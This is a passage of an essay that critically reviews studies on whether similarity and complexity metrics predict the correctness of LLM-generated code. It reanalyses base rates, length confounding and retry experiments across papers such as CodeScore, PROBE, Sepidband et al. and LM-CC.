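In their paper, they checked this on 854 pairs from the data used to evaluate CodeScore, in which language models had written the candidates. They labelled the pairs in the same way. No pair had a surface similarity of at least 0.90 and agreed on at most 10% of inputs, while 6.9% had a surface similarity of at most 0.65 and agreed on at least 90% of inputs. Most of the remaining candidates neither looked nor behaved much like the reference.

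So LoCaL's extreme look-alikes are rare in practice, at least among these programs. Models seldom reproduce a reference almost word for word, so they seldom produce a near copy with a fatal change. Correct programs that look different from the reference are a more common problem. *CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to use language models as judges instead.

I would not read too much into the zero, though.

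The threshold covers only programs that fail on nearly every input, so it excludes the age counter's mutant, which would be wrong on about one list in twenty. Strong models are more likely to produce such near misses, and the models here were weak by current standards. In one of the datasets behind these pairs, the average program passed only 28% of its tests.

Correlations on ordinary output give a better idea of everyday performance. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) compared several metrics with test results, program by program. For Python programs that Codex wrote for HumanEval, CodeBLEU's correlation with passing was 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation. On MBPP-Eval, a larger set of short Python tasks, its correlation with the share of tests passed was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4%. CodeBERTScore reached 0.39 and 0.30 on the same two datasets.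 CodeScore, a model trained to predict test results, did much better on MBPP-Eval. It used the task description instead of a reference and reached 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

### Retraining CodeScore

If CodeScore's errors come from its training data, better data might fix them. Dristi and Dwyer trained small versions of CodeScore on 2,026 pairs each and varied the share that came from LoCaL. The average error on held-out LoCaL pairs was 0.46 with no LoCaL pairs in the training data, 0.22 with 10%, 0.15 with 20%, and 0.07 with only LoCaL pairs. Over the same range, the error on ordinary pairs rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

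This is encouraging, but Dristi and Dwyer rightly call the study exploratory. The published CodeScore, trained on far more data, has an error of 0.08 on ordinary pairs. The small versions were poor to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose. Nearly all of LoCaL's look-alikes are wrong and nearly all of its dissimilar pairs are equivalent, so a model could score well by reversing the old bias and treating close resemblance as a sign of a broken program. The held-out pairs wouldn't reveal this because they follow the same pattern, but testing on correct near copies, such as references with one variable renamed, would.

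### Ranking models and judging single programs

CodeBLEU is much better at showing which model writes better code. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) had six models solve 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages, with five attempts at each problem. They compared each program with up to 250 correct human solutions and kept the highest CodeBLEU score, which reduces the penalty for an unusual approach. They left out Rust because their CodeBLEU tool did not fully support it. They found the scores "broadly aligned with functional correctness at the model level". In their published averages, the correlation across the six models between CodeBLEU and the share of tests passed is between 0.90 and 0.95 in each of the four remaining languages.

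A metric can have a correlation above 0.9 with correctness across models but only 0.2 or 0.3 across individual programs, because averaging over many programs reduces noise. Suppose, in an invented example, that correct programs have an average CodeBLEU of 0.60 and wrong ones 0.50, with scores normally distributed and a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups. If we pick one correct and one wrong program at random, the correct one scores higher only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that gets 70% of its programs right would have an expected average of 0.57, and one that gets 40% right would have 0.54. With 1,651 programs from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.007, so the better model will almost always have the higher average, even though the metric is no better at judging individual programs.

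Across models, average similarity to the references and average correctness can rise together even if, within each model's output, the correct programs look no more like the references than the wrong ones. A stronger model may write code that is both more often correct and more conventional, and conventional code looks more like the references.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that affect all of a model's programs, such as higher scores for a style that happens to be close to the references. In C++, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash both scored 0.65 on CodeBLEU, although GPT-4.1-mini passed 68% of the tests and Gemini 57%. In Java, Gemini scored slightly higher on CodeBLEU, 0.62 to 0.61, but its test pass rate was ten percentage points lower. So the high correlations mostly reflect the large gap between these two models and the four smaller ones. CodeBLEU is even less reliable for comparing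 languages. The models generally did best on the tests in Python, but their CodeBLEU scores were mostly lowest there, partly because Python allows so many ways of writing the same thing.

One PROBE experiment separates likeness from correctness more directly. When a program failed, Nogueira and colleagues told the model what had gone wrong and let it try again, up to twice. This raised pass@1 by about five percentage points on average, but CodeBLEU hardly moved. The successful repairs were mostly small, such as adding a missing import. Like the small change that broke the palindrome program, they affected whether the code worked but barely changed its resemblance to the reference.

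Nogueira and colleagues accept that CodeBLEU can't replace running the code, and use it to describe how close a failed attempt came to a known solution. When the reference itself runs, evaluators can use it more directly by comparing its output with that of the generated code. Dristi and Dwyer labeled their pairs this way, taking the correct output for each generated input from the reference instead of writing answers by hand. Anyone with a working reference and a safe place to run untrusted code can do the same, which leaves similarity scores for code that can't be run, such as program fragments or code that depends on systems the evaluator doesn't have.

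## Predicting test results from 53 complexity measures

Structural metrics need no reference solution, so they would be much more useful than similarity scores if they could predict whether a program works. Sepidband and colleagues make the clearest claim that these metrics can do so. Their 2025 paper reports "a clear correlation" between pass@1 and certain complexity metrics, then uses those metrics to help models generate better programs.

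### The experiment

The tasks came from four benchmarks: HumanEval (164 problems), a cleaned-up version of MBPP (377 short tasks, typically described in one line), LeetCode (561 programming problems) and BigCodeBench-Hard (148 practical tasks that call many library functions). GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 3.1 model wrote programs for the first three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote them for BigCodeBench-Hard. All of these models are now old. Only each model's first program for a task counted.

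Sepidband and colleagues then computed 53 measures of every program. They used Radon for cyclomatic complexity and the Halstead measures, and added the Maintainability Index, the depth of nesting, and counts of things like lines, loops, comparisons and numbers written into the code. Another 35 measures count how often each Python keyword occurs. Some of the 53 are redundant, such as Halstead's time, which is his effort measure rescaled.

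To predict the test result they used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measures into a probability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b0 + b1x1 + … + b53x53))

Each x is one measure, rescaled to a range similar to the others, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights b. A positive weight means a higher value of that measure makes a pass more likely. In five-fold cross-validation, the regression is fitted to four fifths of the programs and used to predict the results of the rest, and this is repeated until every program has been held out once.

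The researchers ran the regression with all 53 measures and again with smaller sets of the most useful ones, chosen by four different methods. One method ranks measures by their Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs.

### Accuracy beside the base rate

The regression was most accurate on GPT-4o's HumanEval programs, at 0.921. Sepidband and colleagues take this as a sign of a strong correlation, but GPT-4o passed 89% of those tasks, so predicting a pass every time would already give an accuracy of about 0.89.

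The paper doesn't report base rates, but they can be calculated from the pass rates it gives for each model's first attempts in a later experiment. Most programs failed on BigCodeBench, so the base rate there is the accuracy of always guessing "fail". The two right-hand columns use the most accurate of the four selection methods for each pair.

| Benchmark and model | Pass rate | Base rate (calculated) | Accuracy, all 53 measures | Best accuracy with selection | Best accuracy minus base rate (points) |
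|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.872 | 0.921 | +3.1 |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.566 | 0.683 | +12.3 |
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.651 | 0.714 | +3.4 |
| MBPP, GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.680 | 0.740 | +6.0 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.607 | 0.645 | −2.5 |
| MBPP, Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.635 | 0.662 | +11.2 |
| LeetCode, GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.895 | 0.897 | −1.3 |
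| LeetCode, GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.805 | 0.814 | +0.4 |
| LeetCode, Llama 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.642 | 0.693 | +3.3 |
| BigCodeBench, o3-mini | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.432 | 0.595 | −2.5 |
| BigCodeBench, GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.648 | 0.722 | +0.2 |

With all 53 measures, the regression is at or below the base rate for nine of the 11 pairs, and on average it is 2.9 points below. This is probably overfitting. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, for example, the regression had to fit 53 weights with only about 18 failed tasks. Selecting fewer measures helps a lot, and the best selection method for each pair beats the base rate by 3.1 points on average.

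The accuracies mostly follow the base rates, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 11 pairs, so the high figures for GPT-4o on HumanEval and LeetCode mainly reflect how often GPT-4o passed. Sepidband and colleagues describe the metrics as "robust" for LeetCode because GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 0.893 and 0.897 under every selection method. A regression would score about the same if it predicted a pass for nearly every program.

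These comparisons are rough because the pass rates come from a separate table and may not cover exactly the same programs as the regression. That table gives two first-attempt pass rates for GPT-4o on MBPP (0.68 and 0.70) and two on LeetCode (0.91 and 0.92), from separate runs. The calculation uses the lower rate for each benchmark, which favours the metrics. A gap of one or two points in either direction therefore means little.

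The samples are also small. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's gain of 3.1 points is about five programs. Suppose the regression predicted nine failures and was right about seven. That would produce this gain, but nine coin tosses give seven or more heads about 9% of the time. Reporting the best of several selection methods makes a lucky result even more likely. Sepidband and colleagues also don't say whether they selected the measures separately within each fold. If they used all the programs to select them, the held-out programs influenced the choice and the accuracies are too high.

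The metrics seem to help predict test results for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. The gain there is about 20 programs, and two other selection methods came within about two points of the best one. Llama's gain on MBPP is almost as large but less convincing. The regression scored 0.635 there even with all 53 measures, although using all of them gave poor results almost everywhere else. This may be because more than 55% of the programs it was given had passed, in which case the true gain is smaller.

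A measure can help a reviewer choose which programs to check first even if it predicts test results no more accurately than the best constant guess, as with the invented simple and complex programs earlier. Sepidband and colleagues report only accuracy, so a useful ranking could exist even in the rows with no gain. But they present the accuracies as evidence of a correlation, and for about half of the pairs the accuracies are too close to guessing to support that.

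Newer models fail so few tasks on the easier benchmarks that any predictor has less room to improve on always guessing "pass". *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on HumanEval, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only two of the 164 tasks. Always guessing "pass" for that model would be right 98.8% of the time.

Their results also cast doubt on the MBPP rows. GPT-4o failed 14 of their 378 MBPP tasks (less than 4%), but about 30% of the MBPP tasks in the York experiment. The two teams used different selections of tasks, but a gap this large suggests that many of the York failures came from the prompts or the test set-up. Sepidband and colleagues themselves suspect MBPP's terse descriptions. If a description leaves the expected output format open, a sensible program can fail for reasons unrelated to its complexity.

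LeetCode has a similar problem. One task asks for a list, in any order, of all the palindromes that can be made by rearranging a string, and some programs failed because of the order of their answers. Sepidband and colleagues attribute these failures to misread prompts. But if the task accepts any order, a test that requires a particular one is wrong and marks a correct program as failed.

### Hard tasks or wrong programs

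Because each model contributed one program per task, the regression could predict test results well just by detecting which tasks are hard, which wouldn't help anyone choose between two programs for the same task.

Several studies have looked at this using the complexity of known correct solutions, which doesn't depend on what a model wrote. In *Understanding Defects in Generated Codes by Language Models*, Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2024) compared the cyclomatic complexity of HumanEval's solutions with the successes of two small models. The correlation was −0.063, which is indistinguishable from zero, but the models solved only 16% and 7% of the tasks, so there were few successes to explain. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports a clearer link for length. For all six models tested, correct solutions were significantly longer for the tasks the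 model failed than for those it solved.

Sharifloo and colleagues measured several kinds of complexity in the correct solutions and compared them with the number of models that failed each task. They found only weak associations on HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench-Hard, none of them statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, single measures such as cyclomatic complexity and length accounted for up to 32% of the variation in failures. LiveCodeBench solutions average about 30 lines, compared with six or seven on HumanEval and MBPP, so there is more complexity to vary. The association between complexity and failure therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and on LiveCodeBench at least part of it comes from the tasks. (A fair test also has to hold program length constant, which the York regression didn't do.)

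### The direction changes with the model

Programs from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 that failed tended to be more complex than those that passed, with more lines and a greater Halstead length. For GPT-3.5 the pattern was mostly reversed, with several measures higher for the programs that passed. Sepidband and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and Llama overcomplicate their solutions, while GPT-3.5 leaves out necessary details. On HumanEval, however, the failed programs of all three models tended to have deeper nesting and more comparisons.

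Both explanations are plausible, and together they mean that a long program is a bad sign from one model and a good sign from another, so a single complexity threshold can't work for both. The regression avoids this problem because Sepidband and colleagues fitted it separately for each pair of model and benchmark, so a weight could be positive for GPT-3.5 and negative for GPT-4o. They did not test whether a regression fitted to one model's programs can predict test results for another's.

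Anyone who wants to use this method on a new model therefore needs a set of that model's programs with known test results. Testing a few hundred programs to score many thousands might still save work, but the method would not help with a new benchmark that has no tests.

A later study, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), adds to the doubt about the direction of the relationship. Programs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests were longer on average than those that failed, the opposite of GPT-4o's pattern here. In *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026), which covers 340 results for Microsoft's .NET platform, the correlation between correctness and every other metric was below 0.18 in absolute value, so each metric accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in correctness.

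### The even-digits program

Sepidband and colleagues introduce their idea with GPT-4o's even-digits program, which returns even numbers instead of even digits. Its Halstead effort is 94.89, compared with 48.60 for a correct program from their feedback method and 42.79 for HumanEval's solution. They conclude that "some complexity metrics can be predictors of code correctness".

The figures are easy to reproduce. The wrong program sorts its two inputs, then keeps every number in the range that satisfies `i % 2 == 0`. Radon counts four operators (`>`, `+`, `%` and `==`), each used once. It counts eight operands, seven of them distinct, because it treats the whole expression `i % 2` as an operand of `==`. The volume is therefore 12 × log2 11, or 41.5, and the difficulty is (4/2) × (8/7), or 2.29. Their product is 94.89.

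The corrected program replaces that condition with `i in {2, 4, 6, 8}`. Radon counts the whole set as one operand, which leaves three operators and six operands, five of them distinct. The volume is 9 × log2 8 = 27, the difficulty is 1.8 and the effort is 48.60. Most of the drop comes from replacing two operators, `%` and `==`, with the single operator `in`.

The set's contents do not affect the effort. Changing the 8 to a 9 makes the program wrong but leaves its effort at 48.60. Extending the original program's condition to `i % 2 == 0 and i < 10` also repairs it, but this version has six operators and 12 operands, and its effort is 259.2, nearly three times the original's. A function that always returns an empty list has an effort of 0.

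Other measures of the same three programs point in different directions:

| Measure | Wrong program | Corrected program | HumanEval's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead effort | 94.89 | 48.60 | 42.79 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Lines | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Arithmetic operations | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Numbers written in the code | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Effort is the only measure on which the wrong program is clearly more complex than both correct ones. Sepidband and colleagues also list the count of numbers as such a measure, but by a simple count the wrong program has three and the others five. With 53 measures, it is not surprising that some separate one wrong program from two correct ones.

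If the task were reworded to specify even numbers, the program with the highest effort would be the only correct one of the three. GPT-4o misread the description and solved the wrong problem. Sharifloo and colleagues found that misreadings like this explained many of the tasks that all six of their models failed.

### Asking for different complexity

The second half of the York paper uses the metrics to improve programs. It first applies the regression and the Shapley values to programs with known test results to identify the five most influential measures. For GPT-4o on one part of HumanEval, these included Halstead length, effort and the number of lines. For each of the remaining tasks, GPT-4o writes some tests and the model being studied writes a program. If the program passes these tests, the method accepts it. Otherwise, the method tells the model that its program was incorrect and that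 the new one should have "different values" for the five measures. This can happen up to five times, after which the benchmark's own tests determine the final score.

GPT-3.5 improved most, with its pass@1 on HumanEval rising from 0.56 to 0.76. The 35.71% increase given in the abstract is relative to the starting score. Some of the gain came from having more attempts. To check for this, Sepidband and colleagues let the same model retry failed programs without any mention of complexity. Plain retries brought GPT-3.5 to 0.63, so the complexity prompt added another 13 points. Nearly all of this advantage appeared at the first retry, when the score was 0.72 with the complexity prompt and 0.60 without it.

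The advantage was much smaller for the other models and benchmarks. On HumanEval, GPT-4o scored 0.95 with complexity feedback and 0.91 with plain retries, while Llama scored 0.75 and 0.71. The differences were one or two points on MBPP and zero to three on LeetCode. Sepidband and colleagues also added their method to Reflexion, an agent that writes notes on its own failures before trying again. On BigCodeBench, this raised o3-mini's score from 0.39 to 0.48, compared with 0.45 for further retries without the metrics. Across all 13 comparisons in the paper, complexity feedback finished ahead 12 times and tied once, with a median advantage of three points. This consistency suggests that the prompt does help.

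It is much less clear that complexity is the reason. The generated tests decide which programs to retry and when to stop. A program with terrible scores is accepted if it passes, and one with ideal scores is rejected if it fails, so all the information about whether a program works comes from running it. (The tests are not perfect either. GPT-4o's score under plain retries slipped from 0.92 to 0.91, presumably because a faulty test rejected a correct program and the model replaced it with a wrong one.)

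The prompt names five measures but doesn't say whether their values should go up or down, even though the regression's weights contain that information. Sepidband and colleagues suggest that models usually respond by making their code more complex, which would help GPT-3.5 because its failed programs were too simple. By the same reasoning, the prompt should have hurt GPT-4o and Llama, whose failed programs were already too complex, but both did better with it than with plain retries on HumanEval.

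A simpler explanation is that asking for a different length and vocabulary leads the model to write a different program, which has a new chance of being right. Sepidband and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.2, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word most of the time, so a plain retry may produce nearly the same program again.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found an extreme form of this problem. With all randomness removed, his models returned the same program at every retry, so he raised the temperature to 0.8. He then gave three small models up to eight retries on MBPP tasks, with different kinds of feedback. The smallest model scored 0.749 when it started again from the original task, but only 0.688 when it saw its failed program and was told it was wrong. Adding the actual test results didn't change the lower score. When the models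 saw their earlier attempt, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Seeing the earlier attempt did almost no harm to the largest model, so the result may not carry over to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. But it does show that plain retries can be a strong alternative to retries with feedback when they are allowed to vary. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) had already found that repairing failed programs isn't always better than generating the same number of fresh ones, even with GPT-4.

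Two additional controls would separate the effect of complexity from that of variety. One is plain retries at a higher temperature. The other is the same prompt with five randomly chosen measures, or with only a request for a substantially different program. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a control of this second kind for test feedback, giving small models their failed code with either facts from the test run or generic advice in the same layout. The models solved 15 more of 290 hard cases with the facts than with the advice, so the content of feedback can matter, but they solved just as many by starting afresh as they did with the facts.

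One result suggests that the choice of content may not matter. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested feedback on programs that control robots. Feedback matched to the type of failure did no better than feedback meant for a different type (difference −0.8 points, 95% confidence interval −6.3 to 4.8). If the same holds for the York prompt, five arbitrary measures would work about as well as the five the regression selected.

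## Complexity scores once program length is held constant

Longer programs tend to have both higher complexity scores and more mistakes. The York regression did not separate these two effects, and neither did most of the early research on human-written software, where researchers have argued about length for more than 25 years.

### Class size and faults in human-written code

In object-oriented languages, programmers group data and the functions that use it into classes, and by the 1990s researchers had devised many metrics for them. To validate a metric, they scored every class in a system and checked whether the classes later found to be faulty had higher scores. *A Validation of Object-Oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 1999) counted at least fourteen validations of such metrics and warned that a study with no control for class size may exaggerate a metric's effect.

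El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, showed how much this could matter. They studied a large telecommunications framework written in C++ and recorded which classes had faults that caused failures in the field. At first their results looked like everyone else's, with high-scoring classes more likely to be faulty. Once they held class size constant, none of the metrics they studied was associated with faults any more. (Researchers usually cite the 2001 journal version, which has a fourth author.)

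Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to controlling for size because a confounder has to come before the thing it confounds. Many class metrics can be computed from a design before anyone has written code, so size comes later. If an intricate design leads to long code and long code leads to faults, then holding length constant removes part of the design's real effect.

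This is a fair point for someone deciding whether to simplify a design. It matters much less to someone who has the finished program and wants to know whether it works, because that person can easily count the lines and only needs to know what the metric adds beyond the line count.

*Does class size matter?* (2021) treats size as a step between a metric and the faults, as Evanco's objection suggests. It splits each metric's association with the number of faults into a part that runs through size and a remainder. The table gives the results from one of its analyses, with the shares calculated from these two effects. Only the shares can be compared between rows, because the metrics have different scales.

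| Metric | What it counts | Effect through size | Remaining effect | Share through size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | a class's functions, often weighted by complexity | 0.0646 | 0.0099 | 87% |
| Response for a class | functions that a call to the class can set off | 0.0212 | 0.0113 | 65% |
| Coupling | other classes that the class is tied to | 0.0630 | 0.0379 | 62% |
| Lack of cohesion | how little the class's functions share data | 0.0036 | 0.0004 | 89% |
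| Fan-in | classes that use this one | 0.0697 | 0.0296 | 70% |

Weighted methods per class is the closest of these metrics to cyclomatic complexity. Its remaining effect is indistinguishable from zero, and so is that of lack of cohesion. The other three metrics keep some association with faults that size doesn't explain. The results also varied a lot between software systems, so size doesn't fully explain the association with faults in every system.

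Coupling and fan-in describe how a class is connected to the rest of a system. The short benchmark programs that researchers use to judge language models have few or no such connections, which leaves mostly branches and symbols to measure. Those counts are the most closely tied to program length.

### How well a model handles the code it is given

*Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) controls for program length and tests whether a language model does worse on programs with high complexity scores. The model receives these programs as input, whereas the York experiment applied the metrics to programs that models had written.

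Xie and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 repair 271 faulty programs, translate 535 programs into another programming language, and predict the result of running 162 programs. They scored the input programs on cyclomatic complexity, Halstead difficulty, the Maintainability Index and cognitive complexity.

Every program in the repair task is broken, so differences in their scores can only help show which ones are harder to fix, not which ones are correct.

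Xie and colleagues ranked the programs by a metric, divided the ranking into about ten equal groups, and took each group's median score and average success rate. They then calculated a rank correlation over those ten or so points rather than over individual programs.

Averaging makes a weak association look strong, as it did when CodeBLEU's averages ranked whole models. If a model translates half of 535 programs successfully, and complexity and success have a correlation of −0.2 across single programs, complexity accounts for 4% of the variation in success. When the programs are grouped by complexity into ten sets of 53 or 54, averaging each set cancels out most of the chance differences. If success declines steadily with complexity, the correlation across the ten averages will be around −0.83, which accounts for 69% of the variation between groups. A correlation of −0.3 across single programs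 becomes about −0.92. The group correlation can show whether there is a trend, but it is a poor measure of how well the score predicts the outcome for any one program.

The procedure also inflates the figures because Xie and colleagues repeated each analysis with 9, 10 and 11 groups and reported the statistically significant result with the largest absolute value. They did this to make the estimates more stable, but picking the largest of several results biases them upwards.

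Xie and colleagues held code length constant by calculating partial correlations. With only ten points, a partial correlation can be unstable if the metric closely follows length. Suppose the metric correlates with length at 0.9 and length correlates with success at −0.9. If the metric correlates with success at −0.85, the partial correlation is only −0.21, but if it correlates at −0.95, the partial correlation is −0.74. Swapping two groups three places apart in the success ranking could cause that whole difference.

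**The results.** Four metrics and three tasks make 12 length-controlled correlations, and five of them remained statistically significant. One was very strong: Halstead difficulty correlated with success on the repair task at −0.93. (With ten groups, a partial correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.67 to be significant at all, so any significant result will look impressive.)

Chance is unlikely to explain all five significant associations. If none of the 12 associations were real, fewer than one would be significant on average, though choosing among three groupings could raise that average to nearly two. It is also plausible that Halstead difficulty would remain significant once length is held constant, since it is less tied to length than Halstead volume is.

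Xie and colleagues conclude that the classical metrics have "no consistent correlation" with the model's performance. This is accurate because most of the associations disappear and no metric stays correlated with performance on every task, but shortening it to "no correlation" would be inaccurate. The abstract of the February preprint limits the claim to code of constant length, but the abstract of *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models* as published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, omits this condition. The lay summary published with it includes the condition, saying that the metrics "no longer consistently correlate" once length is controlled, which implies that they did before. The preprint's text and table are also inconsistent on cognitive complexity, so those results deserve less weight.

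*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also points to length. It describes a classifier that used static features of a program to predict, with only modest success, whether a model would understand it. The features the classifier relied on most often were related to code length, and the rest of its predictive power was spread across dozens of small details, such as how often particular low-level instructions occurred.

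Results look very different in a study that did not control for length. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) asked two older models to predict the output of 300 Python functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was right on 93.5% of the low-complexity functions but only 52.8% of the high-complexity ones, and the smaller CodeLlama fell from 87.0% to 47.2%. The same team had earlier found no link between complexity and success on HumanEval.

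Complexity may well explain part of these large drops, but the low- and high-complexity functions came from different sources, so length, subject matter and type of input probably changed too. All 108 low-complexity functions came from HumanEval, MBPP and CRUXEval (a set of short functions for testing output prediction), while all 72 high-complexity functions came from LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard. The regression includes four measures of complexity but no separate term for length or source. Two of those measures, cyclomatic complexity and a count of decision points, are nearly the same number.

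### LM-CC

Xie and colleagues think the classical metrics fail because they measure what people find hard. They propose a replacement, LM-CC, which divides code using a language model's uncertainty. A tool computes it in four steps.

1. It removes the comments and splits the program into tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words. A language model (here CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters) reads the tokens in order and gives a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy at that point is −Σ p log p. It is zero if the model is certain what comes next and high if many continuations seem likely.
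2. It marks a boundary wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold, set at the 67th percentile of token entropies, and wherever the syntax has a natural break, such as the start of a loop. The stretches between boundaries are called semantic units.
3. It arranges the units in a hierarchy, using the boundaries and the indentation. The whole program is at the top, and the body of an "if" is one level below the "if".
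4. It gives each unit v a branching factor b(v), the number of units directly below it, and a level d(v), its depth in the hierarchy. The score is a weighted sum over all units:

LM-CC = Σ [α b(v) + (1 − α) d(v)], with α = 0.8

Xie and colleagues show how LM-CC differs from cyclomatic complexity by comparing two programs with n "if–else" statements each. One program has them in a row, and the other nests each one inside the one before. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of n + 1, but LM-CC rises in proportion to n for the first program and n² for the second, which matches the intuition that deep nesting is harder to follow.

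With the paper's actual weights, and counting only the units that the syntax creates, as its proof does, LM-CC is 4n + 0.2 for the row and 0.2n² + 2.2n + 0.2 for the nested version. The nested version therefore scores higher only when n is greater than 9.

| Number of "if–else" statements | Cyclomatic complexity, both | LM-CC, in a row | LM-CC, nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
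| 20 | 21 | 80.2 | 124.2 |

Up to eight statements, the nested version gets the *better* score, and it only becomes worse at ten. Few programmers nest conditions that deeply. (High-entropy tokens add more units in real code, which could move the crossover.)

The cause is the branching term, which has 80% of the weight. Every unit except the top one sits directly below exactly one other unit, so the branching factors add up to the number of units minus one. Most of LM-CC is therefore a count of units, and longer programs tend to have more of them. Xie and colleagues prove that two programs of equal length can have very different hierarchies, but that only shows that length doesn't fully determine the score, which is also true of cyclomatic complexity.

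LM-CC needs the same control for length as the older metrics, and Xie and colleagues apply it. With length held constant, LM-CC's correlation with success was −0.93 for repair, −0.97 for translation and −0.92 for execution. These correlations are more consistent than those of any classical metric. On repair, though, LM-CC only matches Halstead difficulty, which can be computed without a language model. The correlations also come from group averages and involve the same choice among groupings. Xie and colleagues chose the weight of 0.8 by trying different values on these three tasks, so the tasks can't serve as an independent test of it. The repair results were quite sensitive to the weight.

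Xie and colleagues also tested whether lowering a program's LM-CC improves the model's success, because a correlation doesn't show that LM-CC captures the cause of the difficulty. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite each program up to ten times and kept rewrites with a lower LM-CC and the same cyclomatic complexity. They included only programs whose original LM-CC was fairly high for their task, then compared the model's success on the original and rewritten versions.

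| Task | Programs | Success before | Success after | LM-CC before | LM-CC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 58 | 13.4% | 16.2% | 77.7 | 72.5 |
| Translation | 99 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 45.9 | 40.9 |
| Execution | 60 | 97.8% | 98.3% | 12.9 | 9.4 |

The gain on repair is 20.9% relative to the starting rate, or 2.8 percentage points, which is between one and two of the 58 programs. The gain on translation is about four of 99 programs. The gain on execution is about a third of one program, so it must be an average over several runs. Xie and colleagues report that all three gains are statistically significant.

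Even if the gains are real, lower LM-CC may not have caused them. Xie and colleagues asked DeepSeek to improve the code's "comprehensibility and readability" and didn't mention LM-CC, so a rewrite could help through clearer names or a more familiar style, with the lower score as a side effect. Comparing these rewrites with others that left LM-CC unchanged would help separate the two explanations. Xie and colleagues also didn't restrict the rewrites' length, so some may simply have been shorter. In the repair task, they required the rewritten program to keep failing its tests, but a rewrite could fix one of two faults and still meet that requirement.

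This experiment also shows why LM-CC can't judge correctness. The rewritten programs for translation and execution had to pass the same tests as the originals, and those for repair had to keep failing. LM-CC fell in all three groups, although no program's test verdict changed.

The age counter and its mutant are a small example of this. Entropy at each token depends only on the text before it, so it is the same at the comparison sign whether that sign is `>=` or `>`. The scores could differ only if the changed sign pushed the entropy of some later token across the threshold, and the formula gives no reason to expect that to favour the correct version. LM-CC estimates how hard a piece of code will be for a model to work with. Xie and colleagues suggest using it to choose which code should get extra reasoning or an external tool, which doesn't require the score to show whether the code is correct.

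### Findings in 787,562 pairs of functions

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), the largest recent comparison of human and generated code, reports in its abstract that complexity metrics "carry little signal" once size is controlled. It compares 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects with versions that three models wrote from the comment describing each function. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and one from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C).

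Improta and colleagues found that complexity adds little to length as a predictor of static-analysis warnings. They ran tools such as Pylint over every function, counted the suspected defects and security weaknesses, and correlated those counts with the metrics. They ran no tests, because no test suites exist for so many functions taken from real projects, and they state that the study doesn't measure whether the code is correct. It therefore can't show how well complexity predicts failure.

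Complexity metrics correlate much less with warnings once program length is held constant. In human-written Java, cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume each had a correlation of about 0.49 with the number of suspected defects. Holding the number of lines constant reduced these correlations to 0.13, 0.15 and 0.05, and changed the Maintainability Index's correlation from −0.51 to −0.01. Security findings were even less related to structure. After the same adjustment, no metric's correlation with them exceeded 0.21 in absolute value for any language or author.

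These figures are low even though the comparison favours the metrics. The list of suspected defects includes rules against high cyclomatic complexity in Java and too many nested blocks in Python, so a function can trigger a warning for being complex, which builds some correlation into the data. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for software that combines prompts with ordinary code, where 42 of 52 candidate metrics gave no signal beyond code size.

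The associations that survived in the function pairs were narrow. In C, functions with more parameters had more warnings about how functions connect to each other (a correlation of 0.56 for human code). Much of this comes from a single rule that warns when a caller could easily swap two parameters, which can apply only to functions with at least two. In DeepSeek-Coder's Python, functions with a lower Halstead volume had more warnings about how functions and classes are organised (−0.45). Improta and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to produce simple scaffolding that the program never uses.

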